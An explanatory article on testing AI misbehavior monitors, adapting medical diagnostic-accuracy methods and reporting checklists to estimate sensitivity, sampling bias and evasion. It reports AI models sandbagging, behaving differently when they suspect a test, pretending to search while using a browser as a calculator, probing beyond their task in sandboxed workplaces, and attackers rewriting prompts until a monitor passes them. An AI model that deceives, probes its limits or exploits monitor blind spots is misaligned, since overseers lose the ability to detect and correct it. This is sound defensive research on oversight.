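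People who search transcripts for misbehavior may likewise find mostly the cases that a monitor catches easily. AISI used cheating that people had found by hand to estimate the miss rate of one of its monitors, which looks for cheating in evaluations. It cautioned that the monitor might miss some instances, and presented its counts of cheating attempts as lower bounds. If the examples found by hand were easier to detect than average, the true miss rate is higher than the estimate.

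Agreement between reviewers doesn't guarantee that they are right. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) tested whether monitors could tell when an AI service had leaked one customer's data to another. In each test, a user asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant gives either the user's own or another customer's. For each of 40 kinds of detail, Xu wrote two values meant to be equally plausible, so that no one could spot a leak from the transcript alone. Two leading language models checked the pairs and approved all 40.

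A count showed that they were wrong. In 28 of the pairs, one value was clearly larger, later or higher in rank than the other, and in 25 of those it was the other customer's. If Xu had assigned the values by coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 37,000 tries. A monitor could therefore beat chance just by flagging large, late or high-ranking values.

Xu then rebuilt the benchmark, drawing each pair at random from a pool and randomly choosing which value belonged to the user. This overturned three of the original findings. For example, monitors with access to the user's true data had scored 90% accuracy on the original benchmark but scored only 68% on the new one. They had been relying partly on the size of the values.

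### Questions that one transcript can't settle

Xu's corrected benchmark also shows that even better reviewers can't recognize some kinds of misbehavior from a single conversation. An assistant that agrees with a user's opinion may be giving its honest view or flattering the user, and the words can be identical in both cases. The difference appears only if someone runs the conversation again with the user holding the opposite opinion. Xu argues that the same is true of sandbagging and behaving differently under observation, because we define them by comparing two runs.

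The limit follows from the definition of balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Let *A* be the set of transcripts that a monitor approves. If P₀(*A*) is the probability that a harmless run produces a transcript in *A*, and P₁(*A*) is the same probability for a violation, then

Balanced accuracy = ½ × [P₀(*A*) + 1 − P₁(*A*)] = ½ + ½ × [P₀(*A*) − P₁(*A*)]

The last bracket can't be larger than the greatest difference between the two probabilities for any possible set of transcripts, which statisticians call the *total variation distance*, or TV. So

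Balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

If harmless runs and violations produce the same transcripts equally often, TV is 0 and no monitor can beat 50%. A human labeler who sees only the transcript can't either.

On the corrected benchmark, language models averaged 50.5% accuracy when given one transcript. They averaged 50.4% when also told to imagine a second run in which the other customer's data was different. When given a real second run and told to compare the two values, they averaged 90%. On a similar test of flattery, models given a second run and a comparison rule averaged 84%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%.

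A poor score doesn't prove that a question is unanswerable. Xu made some leaks obvious, with a blood type in place of a delivery address. A 20-line program caught all of them, but the language models averaged only 61%. Adding an instruction to check whether the value was the right kind raised the average for seven of the models from 59% to 84%. The strongest models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, were also well behind the best of 2026.

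For properties like these, testers need to either label the cases using a second run or build cases so that they know the answers. The two runs should differ only in the thing under study. If the second prompt also changes what the model believes, as "You are Qwen" seems to have done, a different answer isn't evidence of a lie.

A language model's wording also varies from run to run, so testers have to decide which differences count. When monitors compared only the requested detail, they wrongly flagged 0.9% of harmless cases but caught 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. When they looked for any difference, they caught 90% of those leaks but also flagged 76% of harmless cases.

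Xu did not test sandbagging itself. A second run has a further weakness there, because a model that recognizes the rerun as a check may behave well until it ends.

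## How can a monitor be tested fairly when real misbehavior is rare?

Testers may have very little real misbehavior to label, even if they can label every case correctly. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, calculate that a usable estimate of sensitivity takes about 100 confirmed positive cases. If 1 transcript in 1,000 contains misbehavior, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 transcripts to find that many. Testers can instead stage misbehavior, or sample real traffic unevenly and correct for that afterward.

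### The case for staged tests

The most serious misbehavior may not have happened yet. Developers want a monitor ready before any agent secretly sabotages safety research, so they have to test it on staged sabotage.

Staged tests are also a quick way to reject bad monitors. A developer with 50 probe designs can try them all on staged cases and reject any that miss blatant sabotage. The exception is a detector of deceptive intent, which may be right not to flag a model that is only playing a role.

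Medical researchers sometimes choose a case-control design knowing that it may inflate measured accuracy. *A directly comparative two-gate case–control diagnostic accuracy study* (Ukoumunne, Hyde et al., 2017) compared two hearing tests for children starting school. About 0.5% of these children have impaired hearing, so finding 80 affected children would have meant testing 16,000. The researchers instead recruited 75 children from hearing clinics and 240 from schools.

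The standard test had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 82%, compared with 89% and 87% for a newer device. Ukoumunne and colleagues warn that all four figures may be too high, partly because they tested the children somewhere quieter than a school. The ears that at least one test missed had milder hearing loss, with an average hearing level of 28 decibels, than the ears that both caught, which averaged 48. A study with more mild cases would therefore probably have found lower sensitivity.

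They expected the comparison between the tests to be more reliable, since the design would inflate the measured accuracy of both. In a conference abstract (Gopalakrishna, Langendam and colleagues, *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, 2017), members of the team gave the same reason for keeping case-control studies as an option, though they urged caution about the exact size of the difference. The argument is weaker for AI monitors, because easy cases may not help two monitors equally. A probe trained on prompted lies may gain much more from a test full of prompted lies than a language model that reads transcripts would.

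The hearing study also gave the full hearing test to the children from schools instead of assuming their hearing was normal. Of the 155 impaired ears it found, 48 belonged to these children. Testers of monitors should likewise check for misbehavior in the transcripts they plan to use as harmless examples.

A study of childhood psoriasis, which doctors often mistake for eczema, shows how to make a case-control design inflate accuracy less. As controls, Burden-Teh, Murphy and colleagues (2019) chose children with other scaly rashes, nearly all of them eczema, instead of children with healthy skin. Their *Protocol for a case–control diagnostic accuracy study to develop diagnostic criteria* stated that the design would probably overestimate accuracy. They considered it suitable for an early study and said that later studies would have to test the criteria on the patients the criteria were meant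 for.

*Identifying the best predictive diagnostic criteria for psoriasis in children* (2021) reported that the best set of criteria had a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 73%. Both fell short of the researchers' 80% target, even though the study's design probably inflated them. The main study left out children whose diagnosis was uncertain, but the researchers recruited them separately and planned to ask later whether the diagnosis had changed. Testers of monitors could likewise keep ambiguous transcripts in a separate group.

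### Drawing cases from one stream

When real cases of misbehavior exist, testers can sample them separately from cases without misbehavior and still account for how common each is. Medical researchers call this *nested case-control sampling*. They identify who has the disease within a defined group of patients, then select all or some of those people and a random share of the people without it. Because they know what share they selected, they can estimate the results for the whole group.

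Biesheuvel and colleagues tried this with 1,295 patients whose doctors suspected a blood clot in the leg. Ultrasound found a clot in 289 of them. A blood test called D-dimer was abnormal in 271 of the 289 and in 621 of the other 1,006, so its positive predictive value was 271/892, or 30%.

Biesheuvel and colleagues then kept all 289 patients with clots but only 289 of those without, a sampling fraction of 28.7%. On average, 178 of these controls had an abnormal result. The predictive value seems to be 271/(271 + 178), or 60%, until one divides the false positives by the sampling fraction:

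PPV = true positives / (true positives + false positives / sampling fraction) = 271 / (271 + 178/0.287) = 30%

Researchers drew 100 samples at each of four ratios of cases to controls, and the typical results matched those for the full group. This correction is impossible in an ordinary case-control study because the number of people the controls represent is unknown.

To do the same for a monitor, a developer first defines the stream of traffic, such as every coding-agent session at one company in March, then records how many transcripts it contains and what fraction of each group the testers draw. These fractions can't be calculated for a test set that pairs prompted sabotage with everyday chat, because the two didn't come from the same stream.

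Biesheuvel and colleagues' design reduces the number of people who need the test under study, but it requires the reference standard for everyone. Most AI monitors can easily read every transcript, while careful labeling takes people a long time. Developers therefore usually need to sample transcripts based on whether the monitor flagged them, and label only the sample.

### A two-stage review

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000,000 transcripts and flags 4,000. Reviewers read all the flagged transcripts and confirm misbehavior in 800. They also read a random 5,000 of the 996,000 unflagged transcripts and find misbehavior in 2.

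| | Transcripts | Reviewed | Misbehavior found | Transcripts each reviewed one stands for | Estimated total misbehavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,000 | 4,000 | 800 | 1 | 800 |
| Not flagged | 996,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 199.2 | 398 |

The estimated sensitivity is 800/(800 + 398), or 67%. Without the sample of unflagged transcripts, it would have seemed to be 100%. Including the two missed cases without weighting them would give 800/802, which is still nearly 100%.

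The 67% estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only two cases. A sample of this size could contain two missed cases if the monitor had missed as few as 48 in total or as many as 1,440, so the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 36% to 94%.

Even if the reviewers had found no missed cases, they couldn't claim a sensitivity of 100%. When a random sample of *n* contains no cases, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Here the monitor could still have missed up to about 600 cases, so its sensitivity could be as low as 57%. To show that it was at least 90%, the reviewers would have to read about 34,000 unflagged transcripts and find no misbehavior.

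This is far more reading than companies now do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that people at Anthropic review about 50 transcripts a week, out of roughly 100,000 flagged. At that pace, the 9,000 reviews in the example would take almost three and a half years. AI reviewers could do most of the reading, but people would then have to check a sample of their labels, including "harmless" labels.

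Mohl and colleagues did a review of this kind. They built "scanners", language models that search transcripts for flaws in tests of AI agents, such as an answer left where the agent can find it. Natural examples were rare, so they staged some to help develop the scanners but left the staged ones out of the final test. For that test, they aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, and they weighted each by the number of transcripts it represented.

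GPT-5.4 caught an estimated 70% of the cases in which an agent had improper access to the answer (95% confidence interval 58% to 84%). For broken tools the estimate was 74%, but the interval ran from 42% to 100%. Mohl and colleagues had hoped for 100 confirmed cases but struggled to get that many, even though they reviewed extra flagged transcripts.

Their reviewers could also see the scanners' output. This helped them notice flaws they might have missed, but it may also have made them more likely to agree with the scanners, which would make sensitivity look too high. A safer procedure is to mix flagged and unflagged transcripts and hide which are which, at least until the reviewers have recorded a first judgment.

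### Searching where misses are likely

Reviewers can find more missed cases by checking transcripts where the monitor is likely to fail, such as those that scored just below the threshold or that a different monitor flagged, but finding more cases doesn't always give a better estimate.

In the example, suppose a second monitor picks out 20,000 of the unflagged transcripts, and reviewers read 2,500 of these and 2,500 of the remaining 976,000. If the 20,000 contain half of the missed cases, the reviewers will find about 25 cases instead of 2. But the standard error of the estimated number of missed cases (the typical error due to sampling) stays at about 280, because the other half are scattered through the larger group, where each case found adds 390 to the estimate.

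If the 20,000 contained 90% of the missed cases, the standard error would fall to about 135. The second monitor therefore has to catch most of what the first one misses, which is unlikely if developers trained both on similar data. Reading more of the larger group also lowers the standard error. With 500 reviews in the small group and 4,500 in the large one, it would be about 227 even if the second monitor found only half the missed cases.

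*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli, 2026) describes a method for getting the most from a limited number of labels. It divides cases into groups, samples the cases likely to be more informative more often within each group, and gives them less weight to compensate. Under mild conditions, this gives more accurate estimates than stratification or importance sampling alone, even with a rough guess about where the errors are. A very poor guess can limit the gain.

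OpenAI has used one such signal to look for misbehavior in ChatGPT. According to a post on its alignment blog, it used AI judges to find conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and these were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the company's rules for its models. This signal is useful for discovering new problems, but one that only doubles the violation rate would reduce the number of reviews needed for an equally precise estimate by about 3% at best.

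### Reporting by difficulty

Testers can combine staged and real cases more safely if they report each level of difficulty separately. Here are results for an imaginary monitor, with two guesses about the misbehavior it will meet in use:

| Misbehavior | Caught in the test | Share in use, first guess | Share in use, second guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 190 of 200 (95%) | 60% | 20% |
| Moderate | 60 of 100 (60%) | 30% | 30% |
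| Subtle | 6 of 40 (15%) | 10% | 50% |
| Overall sensitivity | 75% | 77% | 45% |

The bottom row gives weighted averages, so a reader who disagrees with both guesses can put in other shares, which a single overall figure doesn't allow. A reader who can't estimate the shares can still conclude that sensitivity is between 15% and 95%, if the results for each level hold in use.

Reporting accuracy by difficulty level requires a way to grade difficulty that doesn't depend on the monitor. If testers call a case subtle because the monitor missed it, the monitor will always do badly on subtle cases. The hearing researchers could measure difficulty in decibels, but misbehavior has no such scale. Mohl and colleagues' reviewers graded each flaw from 0 to 3 by how clear it was and whether it affected the result, and the scanners generally flagged higher-graded flaws more often. However, the severity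 of an act doesn't determine how hard it is to notice, so testers need to grade severity and difficulty separately. They could grade difficulty by how many of several reviewers notice the problem without help.

The 15% comes from only 40 subtle cases, so its 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 30%. Under the second guess, this uncertainty alone could move the overall sensitivity by 12 percentage points.

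Reweighting test results to an assumed mix of cases requires the assumed shares to be roughly right, and a two-stage review can supply them only if it finds enough missed cases. The monitor must also perform as well on test cases at each level as on real cases at that level. This condition fails if staged subtle sabotage contains traces of the instruction that produced it. The test must also include every kind of misbehavior that occurs in use, because reweighting can't make up for a kind that has no test cases.

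### When a hard test is too pessimistic

A deliberately hard test can make a monitor look worse than it is in ordinary use. Suppose an old monitor catches 90% of misbehavior, and a developer builds a test from the 10% it missed. The old monitor necessarily scores 0% on this test. A new monitor that catches half of these cases, plus everything the old one caught, scores 50% on the test even though it catches 95% of misbehavior in ordinary use. The ambiguous permission requests that Claude Code's auto mode failed on were also chosen to be difficult.

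A model's measured failure rate can be far higher on selected prompts than in everyday use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21% of the harassment prompts in OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had previously caused models to misbehave. In ordinary ChatGPT traffic, the rate was 63 per 100,000 responses, about 330 times lower.

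The hard prompts were also a poor guide to whether a new model would be better or worse than the last. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of harmful content changed by at least half, but results on the hard prompts changed in the same direction in only 7. Three of the six mismatches concerned extremism, where no model had failed on any of the hard prompts even though failures occurred in real traffic. A hard test can therefore miss ordinary failures as well as exaggerate how often rare ones happen.

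Hard tests are still the right choice for finding weaknesses, and for judging a monitor that must withstand attackers who look for them.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested a way to estimate, before a new model's release, how often it will misbehave. They take a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, remove the last reply from each, and have the new model write a replacement. An AI grader checks each new reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as lying about the use of a tool. After release, the same grader checks real traffic, so the researchers can compare their estimate with what happened.

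The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The replays correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes in harmful content. The company's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026), gives a typical error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might appear as 15 or 6.7.

Some errors were much larger. The replays predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses. The real rate was 35.2. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. But in the 11 categories where rates changed a lot, the forecasts had a smaller error in 8.

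Replaying real conversations also reduces the risk that a model will behave differently because it recognizes a test. When classifying transcripts, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of the replays as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and about 99% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests.

Privacy rules limited which conversations the researchers could use. They removed identifying information and included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. These exclusions may matter more for testing monitors than for estimating everyday failures, since someone planning a crime has a good reason to opt out.

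Outside researchers usually can't see such conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges in a companion post, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the estimates were still accurate enough to distinguish common problems from rare ones.

Agent sessions are harder to replay because an unreleased model could do real damage if it repeated the work on live systems. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers had another model simulate the agent's tool responses, using the original session and a copy of the code. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

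The study evaluates models and does not estimate a monitor's sensitivity. A developer could adapt it to do so by running a monitor on the replayed responses and having people review a sample of both the flagged and unflagged ones. The match between forecast and reality doesn't show that the AI graders catch most misbehavior, because any kind they overlook would be missing from both the forecast and the measured results.

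### What sampling can't find

All of these methods depend on reviewers recognizing misbehavior. If reviewers overlook the same share of cases in flagged and unflagged transcripts, the errors cancel and the estimate of sensitivity is still right. But the cases that a monitor misses are probably harder for people to recognize too. If reviewers in the two-stage example recognized every flagged case but only half of the unflagged ones, the monitor would actually have missed about 800 cases, and its sensitivity would be 50% instead of the estimated 67%.

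Testers can check how much misbehavior reviewers miss by slipping staged cases into the review queue and counting how many they find. If the staged cases are easier to spot than real ones, the result will overstate how well the reviewers do. When nobody can recognize the misbehavior from a transcript, such as a leaked address that looks like the user's own, a larger sample makes the result more precise without correcting the error.

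Williams and colleagues make a similar assumption in their search for new kinds of misbehavior. They concluded that GPT-5.4 had introduced none that occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 responses. This assumes that their automated audit detects any new kind that appears at least 10 times among roughly 700,000 responses. Their main evidence for that assumption is that an audit of replayed conversations would have caught calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

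A sample also represents only the traffic it was drawn from. It can't include misbehavior in traffic a company doesn't record, or attacks people invent after learning what the monitor misses. A more capable model with new tools may misbehave in ways that no earlier conversation could have prompted.

Even a large sample of real conversations can miss extremely rare events. OpenAI says its replays can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling more of the riskier conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterward, but that requires knowing which conversations are riskier. Developers still have to rely on staged tests for failures that depend on abilities no model has had before.

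## Which medical reporting rules would suit AI monitors?

Readers can correct for an unrealistic mix of test cases only if the developer reports the mix. Medical researchers have a checklist for disclosing such details, STARD (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy), and in 2025 an international group published a version for tests that use AI. Most items in that version would suit AI monitors with little more than rewording. Reports on monitors need additional items because an AI model, unlike a disease, may recognize that it is being tested, and attackers may look for ways around the monitor.

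### Reporting a study and judging it

Researchers use STARD when they write up a diagnostic accuracy study, to check that they have described the patients, the test and the reference standard fully enough for others to assess the result. The current general version is STARD 2015. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, the protocol for the AI version, explains that a separate guideline was needed because researchers had published much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms without AI-specific guidance, which made the studies hard to assess or compare. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025) present the finished checklist in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. It adds 18 new or modified items to STARD 2015, and more than 240 people took part in agreeing on them.

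People who review other researchers' studies use a different tool, the Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies-2 (QUADAS-2) checklist, to judge how likely each study is to be biased. It includes the question "Was a case–control design avoided?" and another about whether the researchers chose the threshold in advance.

A study can do well on STARD and badly on QUADAS-2. Suppose a developer reports that the positive cases are sabotage the model committed on instruction and the negative cases are everyday chats. This describes the cases properly under STARD. A reviewer using QUADAS-2 would still mark the study down for its case-control design, but could not have identified the problem without the description.

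QUADAS-3 replaced QUADAS-2 in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers now begin by defining an ideal study of their question, then judge the real studies against it. For the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, an ideal study might take a random sample of all the actions users' agents attempt. People with access to the full logs would label each action without seeing the classifier's verdict.

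Reviewers then judge the risk of bias in four areas: the participants, the test, the target condition and the analysis. For the first three, they also judge *applicability*, which is how well the study matches their question. Ji and colleagues' test of ambiguous requests could be a sound measure of how auto mode handles risky cleanup jobs and still have low applicability to ordinary coding.

Reviewers using *QUADAS-3* (2026) now judge each accuracy figure separately instead of giving the whole study one verdict. This would help with AI monitors, because developers often publish figures of very different quality together. Anthropic's first report on auto mode took its false positive rate from 10,000 real tool calls, but one of its two miss rates came from invented examples of data theft. A single grade for that report would underrate the first figure or overrate the second.

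### Ten items to borrow

The table applies ten topics from *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* to monitors, with the original item numbers.

| STARD-AI topic | What the developer would state | Error this would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use (3) | What traffic the monitor reads and what happens after a flag | Using results for blatant attacks to justify a monitor meant for subtle sabotage |
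| Source and selection of cases (7–11) | Where and when each group of cases arose, and whether the sampling was random | Positives and negatives that differ in format or origin |
| Severity of positives (26a) | How many cases there are at each level of difficulty | High sensitivity that depends on blatant cases |
| Alternative diagnoses among negatives (26b) | How many hard negatives there are, and of what kinds | A low false positive rate that depends on everyday chat |
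| Reference standard (16a–16b) | Who or what labeled the cases, using what evidence | Honest mistakes or role-play that count as lies |
| Blinding (17a–17b) | Whether labelers saw the monitor's scores, and whether the monitor could see clues to the label | Labels that follow the monitor, or a monitor that reads the instruction to misbehave |
| Preset threshold (15c) | What data the developer used to set the threshold, and when | A threshold that suits only the test set |
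| Flow of cases (24) | How many cases remained at each step, and why others dropped out | Unflagged cases that nobody checked |
| Unclear and missing results (19–20) | How many cases had no clear score or label, and how the developer counted them | Accuracy that rises because difficult cases are missing |
| Intervals (31) | The counts and a 95% confidence interval for every rate | Firm conclusions from a handful of cases |

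Another item addresses spectrum bias by requiring researchers to state whether the target condition has the same distribution in their data as they would expect among the people the test is for. For most monitors today, nobody knows the answer, and readers should see that next to the accuracy figure.

Medical studies show how much some of these details can matter. Pavlou and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of MRI scans for ruptured silicone breast implants, in which accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of patients with symptoms than in studies of patients without them. A ratio that large must refer to something like the diagnostic odds ratio, since sensitivity can't exceed 100%. They also cite Rutjes and colleagues' 2006 analysis, which found that studies tended to overestimate accuracy by 50% if they didn't enroll every eligible patient in turn.

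How unclear results are handled can also change the AUROC. When researchers pooled studies of CT scans of the heart's arteries and counted every unreadable result as an error, the AUROC was 0.93. When they handled those results in other ways, including leaving them out, it was 0.96 to 0.99.

Monitors also produce unclear results. A transcript may be too long to process, or a language model may give an answer that the software can't read. Pavlou and colleagues recommend counting an unclear result as a miss if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm if not. For a monitor, it makes more sense to count unscored transcripts by what the system does with them. If it lets them through, those that contain misbehavior are misses, and the rest are not false alarms. If it sends them all to a reviewer, they count as flags. Either way, the developer should report how many there were, because an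 attacker might be able to produce unscored transcripts on purpose.

PROBAST+AI, a tool for judging bias in prediction models, has one item that would be useful for monitors. *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* recommends combining such a tool with STARD, and lists "predictors", the inputs a model uses, among the areas the tool covers. A monitor's developer would state what the monitor read during the test and what it can read in use, since a monitor that read an agent's full reasoning in the test may do worse in a product that hides it. The same article recommends TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for prediction models, for describing how researchers developed a model. This checklist would matter mainly for monitors that a developer has trained, such as probes.

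### Two medical checklists applied to AI

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) applied principles from STARD-AI and other medical checklists to a test of language models, because no established guideline covered that kind of study. Four models answered medical questions, many of which lacked important information. Another model, GPT-5.4-nano, monitored the answers and flagged those that were too confident to be safe. It flagged 49.3% of answers to a standard prompt and 24.7% when the prompt told the models to first consider whether they had enough evidence.

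Three physicians then rated a sample of the answers without knowing which model had written them, which prompt it had received or what the monitor had decided. Afrasyab had chosen the first two batches using the monitor's labels, and the physicians considered so few of those answers unsafe that Afrasyab could not estimate the monitor's sensitivity. So Afrasyab added a batch of 72, chosen by the type of question and prompt without looking at any monitor's labels. Judged against the physicians' ratings, the monitor had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 55%.

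The specificity can't apply to all of the answers. A monitor that flags 45% of acceptable answers and every unsafe one must flag at least 45% of any large set, but this monitor flagged only 24.7% of the answers to the second prompt. Chance may account for some of the gap, since the physicians rated fewer than 300 answers, but the monitor was probably also more specific on the answers to the second prompt than on the ones the physicians rated. Readers would need the specificity for each prompt.

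The abstract gives a confidence interval for the main result but none for the sensitivity or specificity. If the physicians had considered, say, 20 of the 72 answers unsafe, flagging all 20 would still be compatible with a true sensitivity of about 86%.

Afrasyab also had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the same answers. Its judgments also showed an improvement with the second prompt, but of 13.1 percentage points instead of 24.7. Afrasyab concludes that researchers should use such monitors to report the direction and relative size of an effect, not actual rates of unsafe behavior.

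In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) used STROBE, a reporting checklist for observational studies in epidemiology. They treated AI agents as a cohort, a group that researchers follow over time. Their first study put 200 agents, built on nine models, through the same 18 tasks in a simulated workplace. They looked for "probing", which included opening something outside the task folder, trying an action the environment blocked, and using private information the agent had found. Nobody told the agents to do any of this. Jiang and Colditz identified probing in the logs with fixed rules, which they checked against a language model and a blinded human reviewer.

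The agents probed in 641 of 3,600 tasks (18%), but all of the probing came from 72 of the 200 agents (36%), which averaged about nine such tasks each. If every agent had been equally likely to probe in each task, about 97% of them would have done so at least once.

A developer who tested a monitor on these 641 cases would therefore learn much less than from 641 independent cases, because many of them would resemble each other. A confidence interval calculated as if they were independent would be too narrow.

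Jiang and Colditz's design could give a monitor's developer examples of misbehavior that nobody requested, drawn from a population of known size. They argue that reports of individual incidents can't be used to calculate a rate because they lack a defined population. However, they did not test a monitor, and they warn that their results don't show how agents behave in actual use.

### What the medical checklists leave out

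STARD-AI includes the software's version number. A report on a monitor should give at least the versions of the monitor and the model it watches, and the date of any written rules the monitor follows. Anthropic changed the model and some of the rules behind auto mode's classifier within months of its first tests. The developer should also say which changes would require a new test. For example, a probe reads one particular model's activations, so replacing that model always requires a new test.

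The unit of analysis also needs its own line. The developer would say whether each rate applies to actions, turns, sessions or agents, use the same unit for detections and false alarms, and state how many separate tasks and models the cases came from.

Researchers who follow STARD-AI describe their training and test data and any differences between them. Researchers testing monitors should also list the kinds of misbehavior that appear in both, because monitors often detect unfamiliar kinds less reliably. Developers should disclose any use of the test cases for tuning, as Anthropic did for its 52 real overeager actions. If the monitor is a language model, public test cases may also have been in its training data.

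STARD-AI has no item for subjects that suspect they are being tested. A developer could report how often the monitored model wrote that it might be in a test, and give the monitor's results for those cases separately. A low count would be only weak evidence that the model took the situation as real, since it may not write down its suspicions.

The checklist also doesn't cover attackers who adapt. A person who wants a model's help with a cyberattack may rewrite the request until the monitor lets it through, whereas a tumor does not change because a hospital has published the accuracy of its scans. The developer should state who tried to evade the monitor, how long they had, and whether they could see its verdicts, and should report the monitor's sensitivity before and after those attempts. If nobody tried, the developer should say so.

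### An example report

Here is a short report for an imaginary monitor, a language model that reviews the transcripts of a software company's coding agents:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Intended use | After each session, the monitor decides whether a person should read the transcript. It can't stop an action. |
| Versions | Monitor 3.0 and coding agent 7.2. A change to either requires a new test. |
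| Unit | One complete session. Each session in the test is a different task. |
| Harmless cases | 2,000 sessions from a random sample of the 61,000 in April, and 200 sessions of authorized security work or file deletion. Reviewers read them all and found no misbehavior. |
| Misbehavior | 400 staged sessions with an instruction to sabotage the task. The monitor could not see the instruction. |
| Reference standard | Tests of the finished code showed whether the agent had carried out the sabotage. |
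| Difficulty | Three reviewers read each session without the monitor's score. Sabotage was blatant if all three noticed it, moderate if one or two did, and subtle if none did. |
| Threshold | The developer set it to flag 1% of harmless sessions from March, before running the monitor on any test case. |
| Flow | The agent did not carry out the sabotage in 40 of the 400 staged sessions. The developer removed these before running the monitor, which left 360. |
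| Missing results | The monitor could not score 10 subtle cases because the transcripts were too long. The company's system lets such sessions through, so they count as misses. |
| Overlap | The monitor's training data included instructed sabotage by an older agent, but none of these tasks. |
| Suspicion of a test | The agent mentioned a possible test in 108 of the 360 sessions. The monitor flagged 87 of these (81%) and 159 of the other 252 (63%). |
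| Attackers | Two employees spent 40 hours rewriting moderate cases to evade the monitor, and saw its verdict after each attempt. |

The results all use the same threshold:

| Cases | Flagged | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant sabotage | 152 of 160 | 95% | 90% to 97% |
| Moderate sabotage | 78 of 120 | 65% | 56% to 73% |
| Subtle sabotage | 16 of 80 | 20% | 13% to 30% |
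| Moderate sabotage after rewriting | 18 of 60 | 30% | 20% to 43% |
| Ordinary harmless sessions | 24 of 2,000 | 1.2% | 0.8% to 1.8% |
| Authorized security work and file deletion | 34 of 200 | 17% | 12% to 23% |

Without these rules, the company might have announced that its monitor catches 95% of sabotage at a false positive rate of about 1%. It might also have pooled the 360 original cases and reported a sensitivity of 68%, a figure that depends on its decision to include twice as many blatant cases as subtle ones. Dropping the 10 unscored transcripts would have raised the sensitivity for subtle sabotage from 20% to 23%.

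The company can also estimate its workload from the report. At a false positive rate of 1.2%, reviewers would have to read about 730 harmless transcripts in a month like April.

The monitor caught more sabotage in sessions where the agent mentioned a test, so it may be responding partly to those remarks. But agents may suspect a test more often when the sabotage is blatant, so the company should repeat the comparison among sessions where the sabotage is equally hard to detect.

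All of the sabotage followed an instruction, so the report provides no direct evidence about unprompted sabotage. A reviewer using QUADAS-3 would have serious concerns about applicability if the monitor was meant to catch unprompted sabotage.

### From the monitor to the whole system

The example report covers only the monitor's own decisions. GovAI has proposed reporting rules for the whole process by which companies monitor their internal agents after the fact. It recommends that companies publish:

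- the fraction of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the fraction of synthetic attacks that reach human reviewers
- the fraction of those attacks that the reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

A fifth recommendation is to make the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, since the second and third figures mean little otherwise.

A monitor's sensitivity can be much higher than the share of attacks a company acts on. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of synthetic attacks, but the company monitors only 60% of its agents' output. After later filters, 80% of the attacks in that output reach reviewers, who escalate 90% of those they receive. If attacks are equally likely in monitored and unmonitored output, the company acts on 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = about 43% of them. It might act on far fewer if an agent could tell which of its work the company monitors.

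Detection time matters because a review after the misbehavior may come too late to prevent damage. STARD-AI includes a different interval, the time between the test and the reference standard, which helps readers judge whether a patient's condition could have changed.

GovAI's proposal and STARD-AI complement each other. GovAI's five recommendations don't cover false alarms, confidence intervals or results by difficulty, all of which the example report includes. STARD-AI has no item for the share of traffic that a monitor never reads.

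Outsiders who see only a public report can miss important evidence about a monitor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors its own use of its models, with sections on important limitations and on the evaluation of its offline monitoring. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

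They still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards. Judging the quality of the monitoring will therefore matter more as models become more capable.

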